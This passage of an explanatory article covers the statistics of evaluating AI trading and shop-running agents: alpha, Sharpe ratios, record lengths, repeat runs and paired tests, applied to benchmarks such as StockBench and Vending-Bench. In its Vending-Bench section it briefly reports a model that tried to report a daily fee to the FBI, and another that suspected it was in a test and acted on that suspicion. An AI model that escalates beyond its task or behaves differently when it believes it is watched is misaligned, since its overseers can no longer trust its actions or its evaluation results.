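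Six models traded in three markets, for 91 runs in total. The table gives average returns from the runs that hid company names and dates, with annual alpha in brackets, all in per cent.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8 (3.5) | −3.7 (−3.0) | 0.9 (−8.4) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 (−1.6) | −8.4 (−8.9) | 13.7 (−9.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 (−1.2) | −5.3 (−1.0) | 16.9 (−2.3) |
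| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 (1.8) | 0.4 (−0.5) | 25.4 (3.6) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4 (−3.2) | 1.4 (0.0) | 7.4 (−2.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 (−8.7) | −1.6 (2.7) | 10.6 (7.7) |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0 | −5.9 | 67.4 |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1 | −18.6 | 17.2 |
| Equal holdings of the 56 stocks | 11.4 | −12.4 | 40.1 |

The regression used the market, company size and momentum, with a growth factor in place of Carhart's value factor. None of the 91 alphas was significant, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79 in absolute value. This is weak evidence about any single run, because a typical alpha had a standard error of 7.2 points a year and would have had to reach about 14% to be significant. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. A useful average alpha is therefore unlikely in these conditions.

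In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the combined size of the gains and losses that made up the return. This isn't the share of the profit that exposures earned, because losses add to the total just as gains do. For example, if market exposure earned 6 points, a lean towards growth stocks lost 2 and alpha was −2, exposures would account for 8 of 10 points, or 80%, even though they earned 4 points net and the whole return was 2.

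The individual trades were no better. Across 9,101 buys and sells, the average decision trailed the S&P 500 fund by 0.10% over the next five trading days, though the interval included zero. Wang also compared the trades with versions that swapped in random stocks from the same sector. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile, with seven runs above the 95th and six below the 5th. When Wang applied the same swaps to whole portfolios, the average percentile was 48.

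The trades also show how comparing with the S&P 500 fund can mislead. Twenty trading days after the agents bought a stock, it had beaten the fund by 1.01% on average, with a t-statistic of 2.8. The stocks they sold had beaten it by 0.94%, so the first figure is not good evidence of skill, because both figures reflect a list of companies that did well.

A trend-following rule, which buys and sells when moving averages of the price cross, earned more than every agent in 2026 and 2020. In 2022 it lost 5.9%, and five of the six models did better. Wang tried five rules, and the other four earned less than the S&P 500 fund in 2026, so this rule's lead comes partly from picking the best of the five after seeing the results. Wang gives no alpha for the rule, and some of its 67.4% gain in 2020 must come from the list of stocks it traded.

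The study tested very small to mid-size models, but not the strongest models of 2026. It called each model once per decision, without tools or long memory, and the agents traded weekly in 56 heavily followed stocks. An agent with web search, private data or a wider choice of stocks could do better. The study also ran the three Claude models with only one random seed per market.

### A positive result under the same scrutiny

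*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) tested such an agent and found a large alpha. Each night from April 2025 to January 2026, a leading US model searched the web and scored about 1,000 large US stocks from −5 to +5. A hypothetical portfolio bought the 20 highest-scoring stocks at the next morning's open, with more money in larger companies, and updated its holdings a day later. It gained about 50%, against 26% for an index of the same 1,000 stocks. After adjustment for six factors, its alpha was 0.184% a day, or about 46% a year, with a t-statistic of 2.46. The model made every prediction before the outcome occurred, so the outcomes could not have been in its training data.

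However, the figures above come from the paper's text, and its tables differ. The tables show an alpha of 0.334% a day, with a t-statistic of 2.96. They also show an average excess return of 0.370% a day, which would compound to over 70% in the regression's 158 trading days. The lower alpha in the text therefore fits the reported 50% gain better.

The estimated beta, about 0.3, is also surprisingly low for a portfolio of large growth stocks. A timing mismatch could explain this. The portfolio's returns run from one morning's open to the next, while the standard daily factor returns run from close to close. If Chen and Pu paired the two, the regression would underestimate beta and count part of the market's rise as alpha. The market-only regression in the tables gives a beta of 0.47 and an alpha of 0.301% a day, which implies that the market earned about 0.147% a day above the safe rate. If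 the true beta were 1, alpha would fall by about a quarter, to 0.22% a day, which is still large.

Trading costs could take another part of the alpha. The portfolio replaced 57% of its stocks on an average day. Chen and Pu put the gap between buying and selling prices at about 0.02% or less, which makes the cost small. But at Wang's basic charge of 0.05% per order, selling 57% of the portfolio and buying replacements would cost about 0.057% a day, nearly a third of the 0.184% daily alpha.

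The ranking offers some evidence of skill. When Chen and Pu divided all the stocks into 50 groups by score, alpha was highest in the top group and fell to around zero by the fifth or sixth. But the largest companies are worth trillions of dollars and the median one about $15 billion, so a few of the largest could dominate a portfolio weighted by size. Replacing the agent's picks with random companies of similar size and sector would show how much its choices mattered. The sample also covers less than a year of a rising market, and the researchers always used the latest version of the model, so the results come from a series of models.

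*Beyond Prompting* (2026) reports alpha for an agent that invents rules for ranking stocks. Two of its rules have t-statistics above 4 after a six-factor adjustment, while others show no significant alpha. The best rules are less impressive if the agent tried many candidates before settling on them.

### From percentages to dollars

Even a genuine alpha says little about how much money an agent can make. A fund that beats its reference portfolio by 2% on $10 million adds $200,000, while one that beats it by 0.5% on $1 billion adds $5 million. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen therefore argued in 2015 that researchers should measure a manager's skill in dollars:

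Value added = q × (R − B)

Here q is the money managed at the start of the period, R is the return before the manager's fees and B is the return of the reference portfolio. Averaged over many periods, this is roughly alpha times assets.

Percentage returns usually shrink as the sum invested grows, because good opportunities are limited and large orders move prices. Suppose an agent's alpha is 10% on a very small sum and falls by one point for every $1 million it manages. On $1 million, its alpha is 9%, or $90,000. The dollar amount peaks at $250,000, when the agent manages $5 million at an alpha of 5%, and falls to zero at $10 million.

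Berk and Richard Green used this effect in 2004 to explain why skilled managers might not beat the market for their investors. Investors move money to managers with good records until the extra size eliminates the managers' advantage. A fund's alpha after fees can then be close to zero even though its manager adds a lot of value in dollars.

Wang's cost formula includes a charge for an order's effect on price, equal to the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading. If volatility is 2% a day, an order for 0.01% of the day's trading costs an extra 0.02%, and one for 1% costs an extra 0.2%. An evaluator who tests an agent with $10,000 therefore cannot assume it would earn the same percentage return with $10 million.

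### Which comparison a claim about earning money needs

For a claim of skill, the evaluator should use alpha or random choices, with trading costs already subtracted from the return. Model and tool costs can stay out of that calculation, because a cheaper model would not make the agent's choices any better. A claim that the agent earns money beyond what its capital would have earned needs dollars:

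Net value added = q × (R − B) − model costs − tool costs

In this version, R is the return after trading costs. Model and tool costs are often nearly fixed, so they matter most when the sum invested is small. An agent with an alpha of 3% adds $300 a year on $10,000. It would need to invest $292,000 to cover the running cost of $8,760 a year from the earlier example.

Research can cost a lot even when the agent trades little. Chen and Pu collected 155,891 scores, which would have cost about $15,600 at 10 cents each. A portfolio earning an alpha of 0.184% a day for 158 days would have needed about $54,000 in capital to cover that cost.

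To test a claim that an agent can support itself, evaluators still compare its profit after all operating costs with zero. Comparing that profit with the reference portfolio's also shows how much of the income came from the starting capital.

### What replaces an index for a simulated shop

There is no index fund to compare a shop's profit with, but the evaluator can calculate what an owner without skill would have made. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models $80,000 each to run an import and export shop for 30 simulated days, ten times per model. The shop has fixed costs of $200 a day, so an owner who bought nothing would finish with $74,000. Six of the models averaged less than that. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged $188,488.

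Fixed rules provide a harder comparison. Business Arena includes scripted rival sellers with simple policies, such as pricing at 1.3 times cost or slightly below the middle of the market. Pan and colleagues also wrote more elaborate strategies that use only information available to the agents. The best of these finished with $436,195 in the same simulated world, more than twice the best model's average. This figure estimates what a good owner could earn, so a model that earns less does not necessarily lack skill. The strategy's writers also knew how the simulator worked, which may have helped them design it.

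Human players offer a more familiar standard, provided there are enough of them and they have similar time, information and practice. The original Vending-Bench used only one person, who finished with $844, so it is unclear whether that result was typical.

Completely random policies are easy to write but usually too easy to beat. A shop that sets prices at random will often sell below cost, and in Business Arena it may be fined thousands of dollars for trading without permits. It is more useful to change one kind of decision and keep the rest, as Wang's swaps do with stocks. Pan and colleagues tested a scripted shop this way over ten versions of the market. On average, it finished with $144,069 under sensible pricing, $93,806 under a fixed high markup, and $35,697 when prices were close to cost. When the purchasing rule was changed, the same shop finished with $80,433 if it bought only the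 cheapest products and $65,816 if it bought in bulk regardless of demand.

These averages aren't directly comparable with the models' scores, which come from a single version of the market. For a fair test, the evaluator should run the simple policies in that same version. Business Arena can also save a shop partway through and continue from that point with different decisions. An evaluator could replace an agent's prices with random legal ones from that day onwards, repeat this many times, and see how much the agent's own pricing was worth.

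## How long a trading record must be

The length of the record determines how small an edge over the chosen comparison the test can detect. A trader who is good but not extraordinary needs a record of several years or even decades to distinguish skill from luck. Four AI trading tests from 2025 covered between 24 and 82 trading days.

### From the Sharpe ratio to a number of years

Over n periods, the standard error of an average return is the volatility divided by √n, so the t-statistic is

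t = (average excess return ÷ volatility) × √n

The part in brackets is the Sharpe ratio for one period, so the Sharpe ratio is a t-statistic without the √n. Pav, in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, calls this a remarkable fact that most practitioners seem not to know. If there are q periods a year for T years, then n = qT. With independent returns, the yearly Sharpe ratio S is √q times the ratio for one period, so q cancels out:

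t ≈ S × √T

The usual threshold of "about 2" is more exactly 1.96, and the expected t-statistic reaches it after (1.96/S)² years.

| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t is 1.96 | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The middle column is too short for planning a test. After 3.8 years, an agent with a true ratio of 1 has an expected t-statistic of 1.96, but luck moves the actual figure up or down with a standard deviation of 1. About half of all such agents would fall short of the threshold. *Power* is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size, and here it is only 50%. Raising it to 80% requires an expected t-statistic 0.84 higher, because a normal variable lands above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. The formula becomes

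T = ((1.96 + 0.84)/S)² ≈ 7.85/S²

The share market in the earlier example had a Sharpe ratio of 0.375, so by this formula it would take 56 years to show with 80% power that shares beat Treasury bills at all. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists ignoring power and minimum sample length among five recurring errors in the use of the ratio.

The formula also works for a shop or a betting account, where the capital in use may be hard to define. In *Testing Sharpe ratio*, Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019) calculate a version by dividing the average daily profit, in money, by the standard deviation of daily profits.

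### How precisely a record measures the ratio

In 2002 Andrew Lo worked out the standard error of the Sharpe ratio itself. If s is the ratio for one period and the returns are independent and normal, the standard error is

√((1 + s²/2)/n)

The s²/2 term accounts for the evaluator having to estimate the volatility as well as the average return. It hardly matters for daily returns, since a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 is only 0.063 a day. The standard error of the yearly ratio is therefore close to 1/√T, where T is the number of years, so it is about 1 after one year and 0.5 after four.

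With one year of data, a 95% interval for the annualized Sharpe ratio is about 3.9 wide. Wang found the same median width by resampling the daily returns of 26 agent runs. Ten years of data still leave a lot of doubt. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives an interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for the US market from 2011 to 2020, an unusually good decade for shares.

These figures assume that each period's return is independent of the last. Lo (2002) showed in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 to get a yearly one is not valid in general. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous month's, a yearly ratio that appears to be 1.0 is really 0.83, and the agent needs a record about 50% longer to reach the same t-statistic. Benhamou and colleagues give the formula for this correction, but their summary of it gets its direction backwards.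 Calm and turbulent days also tend to cluster, and *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a standard error that allows for this.

### Correcting for skew and fat tails

Many strategies earn small, steady gains and occasionally take a large loss. Their returns have negative *skewness*, meaning that the extreme results are mostly losses. They usually also have high *kurtosis*, or "fat tails", meaning that extreme results are more common than in a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. Both make the Sharpe ratio less precise when it is positive. With γ₃ for skewness and γ₄ for kurtosis, the standard error becomes

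√((1 − γ₃s + (γ₄ − 1)s²/4)/n)

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, turned this into two tools. The *Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio* (PSR) expresses how far the observed ratio s is above a chosen threshold s\*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

PSR = Φ((s − s\*)√(n − 1) / √(1 − γ₃s + (γ₄ − 1)s²/4))

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The *Minimum Track Record Length* is the number of periods at which the PSR reaches a required level:

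Minimum length = 1 + (1 − γ₃s + (γ₄ − 1)s²/4) × (z/(s − s\*))²

For a level of 95%, z is 1.645.

López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, gives the example of a fund with 24 monthly returns and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.458, or 1.59 a year. Its skewness is −2.448 and its kurtosis is 10.164. To test whether the true ratio is above zero:

1. The numerator is 0.458 × √23 = 2.20.
2. The correction is 1 + 2.448 × 0.458 + 9.164 × 0.458²/4 = 2.60, and its square root is 1.61.
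3. Dividing gives 2.20/1.61 = 1.36, and Φ(1.36) is 0.913, which is below 0.95.
4. The minimum length is 1 + 2.60 × (1.645/0.458)² = 34.6, so the fund needs 35 months.

If the returns were normally distributed with the same Sharpe ratio, the PSR would be 0.982 and 16 months would be enough. The fund's occasional large losses more than double the length of the record needed.

For daily normal returns, López de Prado's minimum lengths are 10.8, 2.7 and 0.69 years for ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2. These are shorter than the lengths in the middle column of the table above because they use a one-sided test, which is fair if the evaluator decided beforehand to look only for profit. They are also calculated from the ratio the agent achieved, so they can show whether a finished record is long enough. A plan for a new test should instead use the 80% column and a cautious guess at the true ratio.

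A PSR of 0.95 means that an agent with a true ratio of zero would do this well about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean a 95% chance that the agent has skill, because that chance also depends on how common skilled agents are. Benhamou and colleagues make this mistake when they call the 5% a "luck percentage". *Introducing SharpeBench* (Toca, 2026) describes an AI trading benchmark that bases its ranking rule on the PSR and also adjusts for the number of strategies tried.

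The correction uses only the skewness seen so far, so it can miss the risk of a large loss that hasn't happened yet. Pav imagines a hedge fund that secretly sells insurance and has had no claims for five years. Its true average return may be zero or negative, but its record contains no large loss and so shows no sign of skew. No formula applied to past returns can fix this, so the evaluator has to look at what the agent holds. In simulations with three years of daily returns, Pav found that skew distorted the test more than fat tails did.

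### The same calculation for alpha

A claim of skill depends on alpha, which needs its own record length. If one year of data gives alpha a standard error of e points, T years give e/√T, and the time needed for 80% power is

T = (2.80 × e/alpha)²

The median one-year standard error in Wang's runs, 7.2 points, gives these lengths:

| True alpha (points a year) | Years until the expected t is 1.96 | Years for 80% power |
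|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 2 | 50 | 102 |

An alpha of 2 points a year would be valuable to a pension fund, but a test would need about a century to detect it reliably. If the 0.4 points left over for the invented 12% agent were its true alpha, the test would need more than 1,200 years, given the agent's standard error of 5 points.

The standard error depends mostly on how much the agent's returns vary for reasons unrelated to the market and the other factors. An agent that holds many stocks in roughly the index's proportions has less of this leftover variation than one that holds ten. If the more diversified agent's one-year standard error were 3 points, an alpha of 2 points would take 18 years to detect.

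### Why checking prices more often barely helps

When a test is short, evaluators sometimes record the account's value every hour or minute to get more data. This improves the estimate of volatility but barely improves the estimate of average return. If an account grows from $100,000 to $112,000 in a year, its average growth rate depends only on those two amounts and the time between them. The values in between cancel out, because a higher value at noon raises the morning's growth and lowers the afternoon's by the same amount.

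Unlike an estimate of average return, an estimate of volatility becomes more precise when returns are measured more often, because each small movement is a new observation of how much prices swing. For normally distributed returns, the standard error of a volatility estimate is the volatility divided by √(2n), where n is the number of returns. If the true annual volatility is 16%, the standard error over one year is about 3.3 points with twelve monthly returns and 0.7 points with 252 daily returns. The standard error of the year's average return is 16 points in both cases.

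Measuring returns more often shortens the required trading record only slightly. For an observed Sharpe ratio of 1, López de Prado's minimum length is 2.90 years with monthly returns, 2.75 years with weekly returns and 2.71 years with daily returns.

### Many independent bets

An evaluator can learn faster if the agent makes more separate decisions. In 1989 Richard Grinold expressed this in what he called the fundamental law of active management:

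Information ratio ≈ IC × √N

The *information ratio* is alpha divided by the volatility of the leftover returns, and can replace S in the earlier formulas. IC, the information coefficient, is the correlation between the agent's forecasts and what happens. N is the number of independent bets a year.

Suppose an agent's forecasts have a correlation of 0.05 with the outcomes. If it makes one forecast a month about the whole market, its information ratio is 0.05 × √12 = 0.17, and detecting its skill takes about 260 years. With 400 independent forecasts a year, the ratio is 1 and detection takes about eight years. Both cases require 7.85/0.05², or about 3,140 forecasts.

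A similar formula gives the number of sports or prediction-market bets:

n ≈ 7.85 × (v/m)²

Here m is the average profit per bet and v is the standard deviation of that profit. A football bettor who averages a 5% profit on even-money bets, after the bookmaker's margin, needs about 3,100 bets. At one bet per match, that is just over eight seasons of the English Premier League. If the bettor instead backs outsiders that return five times the stake, at the same average profit, v roughly doubles and the number of bets needed rises to about 13,000.

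Testing an agent on prediction markets can be faster. An agent that buys contracts at 50 cents when their true chance of paying out is 55% needs about 780 of them to show skill, before fees. It could collect those in weeks if enough contracts settle each day, while a trader with an alpha of 10 points and Wang's standard error needs four years. A smaller edge requires more contracts, about 19,600 if the true chance is 51%.

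All of these counts assume independent bets. If every pair of n equally sized bets has correlation ρ, they provide only as much information as

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Forty contracts on the same election night with a correlation of 0.3 count as about three. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of simultaneous bets counts as no more than ten.

Wang's 9,101 trades provide less evidence than the same number of independent trades would, because they fell on only about 144 decision days and many agents chose from the same stocks each day. Wang therefore treated all trades on the same day as one cluster when calculating standard errors. An evaluator of prediction-market bets should likewise cluster bets on contracts that depend on the same event.

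### Watching a live leaderboard

The thresholds so far apply to a test that ends on a date fixed in advance. People following a live leaderboard may be tempted to check it every day and announce a result when one looks good. If an agent has no skill, the chance that its t-statistic passes 1.96 in either direction at least once is 14% with five evenly spaced checks, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. With no limit on the number of checks, every agent's t-statistic eventually passes 1.96 in one direction or the other.

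Sequential tests solve this by raising the threshold at each check so that the total risk of a false result stays at 5%. For five evenly spaced checks, there are two standard designs:

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |

The O'Brien–Fleming design makes it very hard to stop early but barely changes the final threshold, so the evaluator has to plan a record only about 3% longer than for a single test to keep 80% power. Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early, but the maximum length is about 23% longer than for a single test. With either design, the evaluator must choose the number of checks, or a rule for spreading the 5% false-positive rate over time, before the test starts.

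A simpler test for betting agents allows any number of checks. Jean Ville showed in the 1930s that a gambler who starts with a fixed sum, bets at fair odds and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in k chance of ever multiplying the money by k. An evaluator can watch an agent betting under these conditions continuously and reject "no skill" at the 5% level if its money ever reaches 20 times the starting sum. By the same rule, an unskilled gambler has up to a 10% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million, the task that Suleyman proposed. A bookmaker's margin lowers that chance. The rule doesn't apply directly to profits from shares, because share prices tend to rise, so even unskilled holders tend to profit.

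### Four published windows

The next table applies the formulas to four trading tests, assuming 252 trading days a year. The last column shows how likely each test was to detect an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 2, which would be excellent for a human fund manager.

| Test | Window | Sharpe ratio needed for t = 1.96 | True ratio needed for 80% power | Chance of detecting a true ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
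| StockBench | 82 trading days | 3.4 | 4.9 | 21% |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 trading days | 4.4 | 6.3 | 14% |
| Agent Market Arena | Two months | 4.8 | 6.9 | 13% |
| DeepFund | 24 trading days | 6.4 | 9.1 | 9% |

A one-sided test lowers the bar a little. Benhamou and colleagues put the required ratio at 3.76 for 50 days and 2.64 for 100.

Chen and colleagues chose StockBench's window, from March to June 2025, partly so that it would be long enough to reduce the effect of short-lived noise. If the gap between an agent's return and the buy-and-hold baseline's had a volatility of only 5% a year, which is low for an agent that trades daily, its standard error over 82 days would be 2.9 points. The best model's lead of 2.1 points would then have a t-statistic of about 0.7. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times and averaged the results, but all three runs covered the same four months.

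A high Sharpe ratio can be statistically significant without being evidence of skill. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports live tests of several kinds of agents in Agent Market Arena, on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. The best result on Tesla shares was a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, from an agent built on GPT-4.1. Over two months, that is a t-statistic of about 2.6, enough to reject a true ratio of zero. But holding Tesla shares over the same period had a ratio of 6.00 and earned more, 46.9% against the agent's 40.8%.

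The agent's Sharpe ratio was 0.47 higher than that of holding Tesla. Even if the agent's daily returns had a 0.9 correlation with Tesla's, the standard error of that lead would be about 1.2. The agent's ratio was 0.98 on the other stock, BioMarin. Holding each of the four assets over the same two months produced ratios of 6.00, 1.77, 0.28 and −1.37, so the choice of asset mattered far more than the agent's lead over Tesla.

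Qian and colleagues criticise DeepFund's 24-day window as extremely limited because it allowed only 24 decisions per stock. A two-month record is better, but the Sharpe ratio needed to tell skill from luck falls only with the square root of the record's length, so halving that ratio requires a record four times as long.

### If the model is obsolete before the test ends

Developers replace models long before a trading record could reach the lengths in these tables. StockBench tested GPT-5 in 2025, and by December 2026 evaluators were testing GPT-6.2 Astra. A live test of GPT-5 with 80% power to detect a Sharpe ratio of 1 would finish in 2033, when few people would care about the result. Wang points out that newer models also couldn't be tested live on the same days, because those days have passed.

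This is a good reason not to run eight-year tests, but it doesn't make an eight-week test more informative. The evaluator can instead choose a question that can be answered in the available time. A market with hundreds of unrelated bets may give a result within a model's lifetime. The evaluator can also test a trading system that switches to the latest model as soon as it appears. That system's record can continue for years, but it measures the whole system, including the choice of models, and provides little evidence about any one model.

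Pooling runs can also reduce uncertainty. The 95% interval for average alpha across Wang's 91 runs was about 5 points wide, compared with about 28 for a single run. An investor or regulator may want to know whether agents of this kind tend to have skill, and the average helps answer that, but it can't be used to pick out one good agent among them.

A short live test can still detect an enormous edge. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 5 would have an 80% chance of passing a test of about 80 trading days. A failure is much less informative. If an agent's observed ratio over StockBench's 82 days were exactly zero, the upper 95% bound on its true ratio would be 2.9, so the test could not rule out that the agent is better than almost any human fund manager.

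## How many runs are needed, and what repeating cannot fix

An evaluator who cannot wait for more months of data can still run an agent through the same month fifty times in a backtest. Repeating the run averages out the luck that comes from the agent. A language model generates text partly at random, so two runs with identical instructions can end up buying different shares. Repeating does not average out the luck that comes from prices, weather and customers, because every run uses the same month.

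### Market variance and run variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. For an average over k runs through one month,

Variance of the average = market variance + run variance ÷ k

Market variance measures how much the agent's expected result changes from month to month. Run variance measures how much repeat runs differ within a month. Averaging k runs in each of w separate months reduces what both contribute to the variance of the average result, to market variance ÷ w and run variance ÷ (w × k).

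Suppose an agent's monthly return has two parts. One comes from the market and has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, roughly that of a portfolio fully invested in shares. The other varies from run to run and has a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Months | Runs per month | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.3 |
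| 50 | 1 | 0.8 |

Fifty runs over the same month still cover only one month of market conditions. If they average a 2% gain, treating them as fifty independent results gives a standard error of 3/√50 = 0.42 points and a t-statistic of 4.7, but the correct t-statistic is 0.4.

Subtracting an index fund's return reduces the luck that comes from the market but doesn't eliminate it, because repeat runs of one model may favor the same shares. If 2 points of shared luck remain, no number of runs in that month can bring the standard error below 2 points.

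To estimate the two variances separately, the evaluator needs at least two months with at least two runs in each. The run variance is the average of the variances within each month. The market variance is the variance of the monthly averages minus the run variance divided by the number of runs per month. KellyBench's five runs per model all used the same football season, so they cannot be used to estimate how much a model's result would change in another season.

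### How noisy the agents are

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run noise on 500 software repair tasks. They combined three models with two sets of tools and two randomness settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The highest and lowest scores from the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who runs each version of an agent once could therefore mistake a 3-point difference caused by noise for an improvement.

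Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero didn't remove the variation between runs. In theory the model then always picks the most likely next word, but small rounding differences on the servers still change some choices. One combination's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at this setting. Runs usually diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then followed different strategies.

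Averaging a score over 500 separate tasks hides much of this noise. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. Results from a simulated business can vary far more because it is more like a single long task, where an early mistake can ruin the rest of the year.

### Giving two agents the same luck

Ranking two agents takes fewer runs if both are tested on the same days. In this *paired design*, the evaluator subtracts one agent's result from the other's for each month, which cancels out luck that affects both equally, and then averages the differences.

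Suppose two agents have the standard deviations above, and one earns 2 points more per month. If each trades in its own months, a test with 80% power needs about 134 months per agent. If they trade in the same months, it needs about 36, or about 18 with two runs per agent per month. Repeat runs help more when the agents share months because pairing removes the market variance.

The market's movement cancels only partly if the agents take different risks. If one has a beta of 1.2 and the other 0.5, the difference between their returns still contains 0.7 of the market's movement, or 3.5 points a month. The test then needs about 60 months with one run each, and no number of repeat runs can bring that below 24 months. A paired test in a single month can show which agent suited that month's market, but that may simply have been the agent with more money in shares.

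In a simulation, pairing means giving both agents the same weather, customers and supplier problems. The evaluator should fix the random numbers for each day and product in advance. If the program draws them one by one as agents act, a single extra email from one agent can change all the random events that follow.

### Vending-Bench and its single human

A simulation also lets the evaluator rerun the agent's environment. In *Vending-Bench*, the agent emails wholesalers, orders stock and sets prices, and a helper agent fills the vending machine. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies and gives each product a typical price, typical sales and a sensitivity to price changes. The simulator combines these with the weekday, season, weather and random noise. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay its $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is cash plus unsold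 stock, valued at cost.

Every model had runs that went badly wrong. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived, decided that the business had failed, and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572, more than its starting $500, because of one good run. Its other four runs failed within days without making a sale.

With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for a model's true average is

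average ± 2.78 × standard deviation ÷ √5

The formula uses 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five results give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. It also assumes that results are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when some runs collapse.

| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.3 |

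Claude averaged $2,218 over five runs, and its worst result was $476. Only three runs ended above $500, so those three must have averaged about $3,370. The standard deviation is therefore at least $1,580, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is at least as wide as $260 to $4,180. The average of second-placed o3-mini, $907, is well inside that interval, although Backlund and Petersson describe Claude's lead as significant.

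The single human player finished with $844 after five hours, beating every model's worst run, but that worst run was usually the lowest of five. A person exactly as good and as erratic as a model would, in a single run, beat the lowest of the model's five runs five times out of six. Backlund and Petersson acknowledge this but still expect people to vary less, partly because the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely.

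### The current Vending-Bench

Vending-Bench 2 adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs averages the results of five runs for most models, but in September 2026 it reported six runs for each of three new models in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model, September 2026 | Runs | Average balance | Published ± |
|---|---|---|---|
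| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6 | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | $10,937 | $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | $10,537 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | $9,619 | $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | $9,235 | – |

The leaderboard doesn't define the "±". If it is the standard deviation between runs, Astra's lead over Opus 5 has a t-statistic of 4.1, above the roughly 2.4 needed for statistical significance with five runs per model. If it is the standard error of the average, the t-statistic is only 1.8. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are effectively tied under either definition.

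There is also no human run to compare with. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in a year, about four times Astra's average.

More runs can't correct an error that all the runs share. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth and suspected throughout that it was in a test. The model recalled how the original paper modelled demand, and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It also ordered too little at a time to get wholesale prices. If its suspicion affects every run, a hundred runs would measure its score in the simulation precisely but still not show what it would earn in a shop it believed was real.

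### How many runs separate two models

The number of runs each model needs, for 80% power, is about

7.85 × (A's variance + B's variance) ÷ (difference in averages)²

Small tests need one or two more, because the evaluator also has to estimate the variances.

The formula can be applied to Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, which lists the result of every business. Claude's five businesses lost $177, $95, $104, $503 and $134, an average of $203 with a standard deviation of $171. GPT-6.2 Astra's five lost $18, $30, $81, $254 and $64, an average of $89 with a standard deviation of $95. The 95% interval for average profit runs from −$415 to $10 for Claude and from −$208 to $29 for Astra. The difference of $113 between the averages has a t-statistic of 1.3, so five businesses per model are too few to rank the two. Confirming a true difference of that size would take about 24 businesses per model.

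Those 24 should not all open on the same day. Faisal reports that all fifteen businesses launched on November 30, Cyber Monday. Launching more that day would have given a more precise measure of how the models did in that unusual week, but not of how they would do in an ordinary one.

Telling models apart quickly gets more expensive as their scores get closer. Andon Labs reports that a simulated year on Vending-Bench 2 costs $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If the published "±" is a standard deviation and Sol varies as much as Astra, confirming Astra's $1,087 lead would take about 16 runs of each, or $14,600. If it is a standard error, the test would take 77 runs of each and about $70,000. Distinguishing Opus 5 from Opus 4.7 would take about 755 runs of each even if the "±" is a standard deviation, so an evaluator could reasonably stop testing and call them equal.

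### One world five times, or three worlds once

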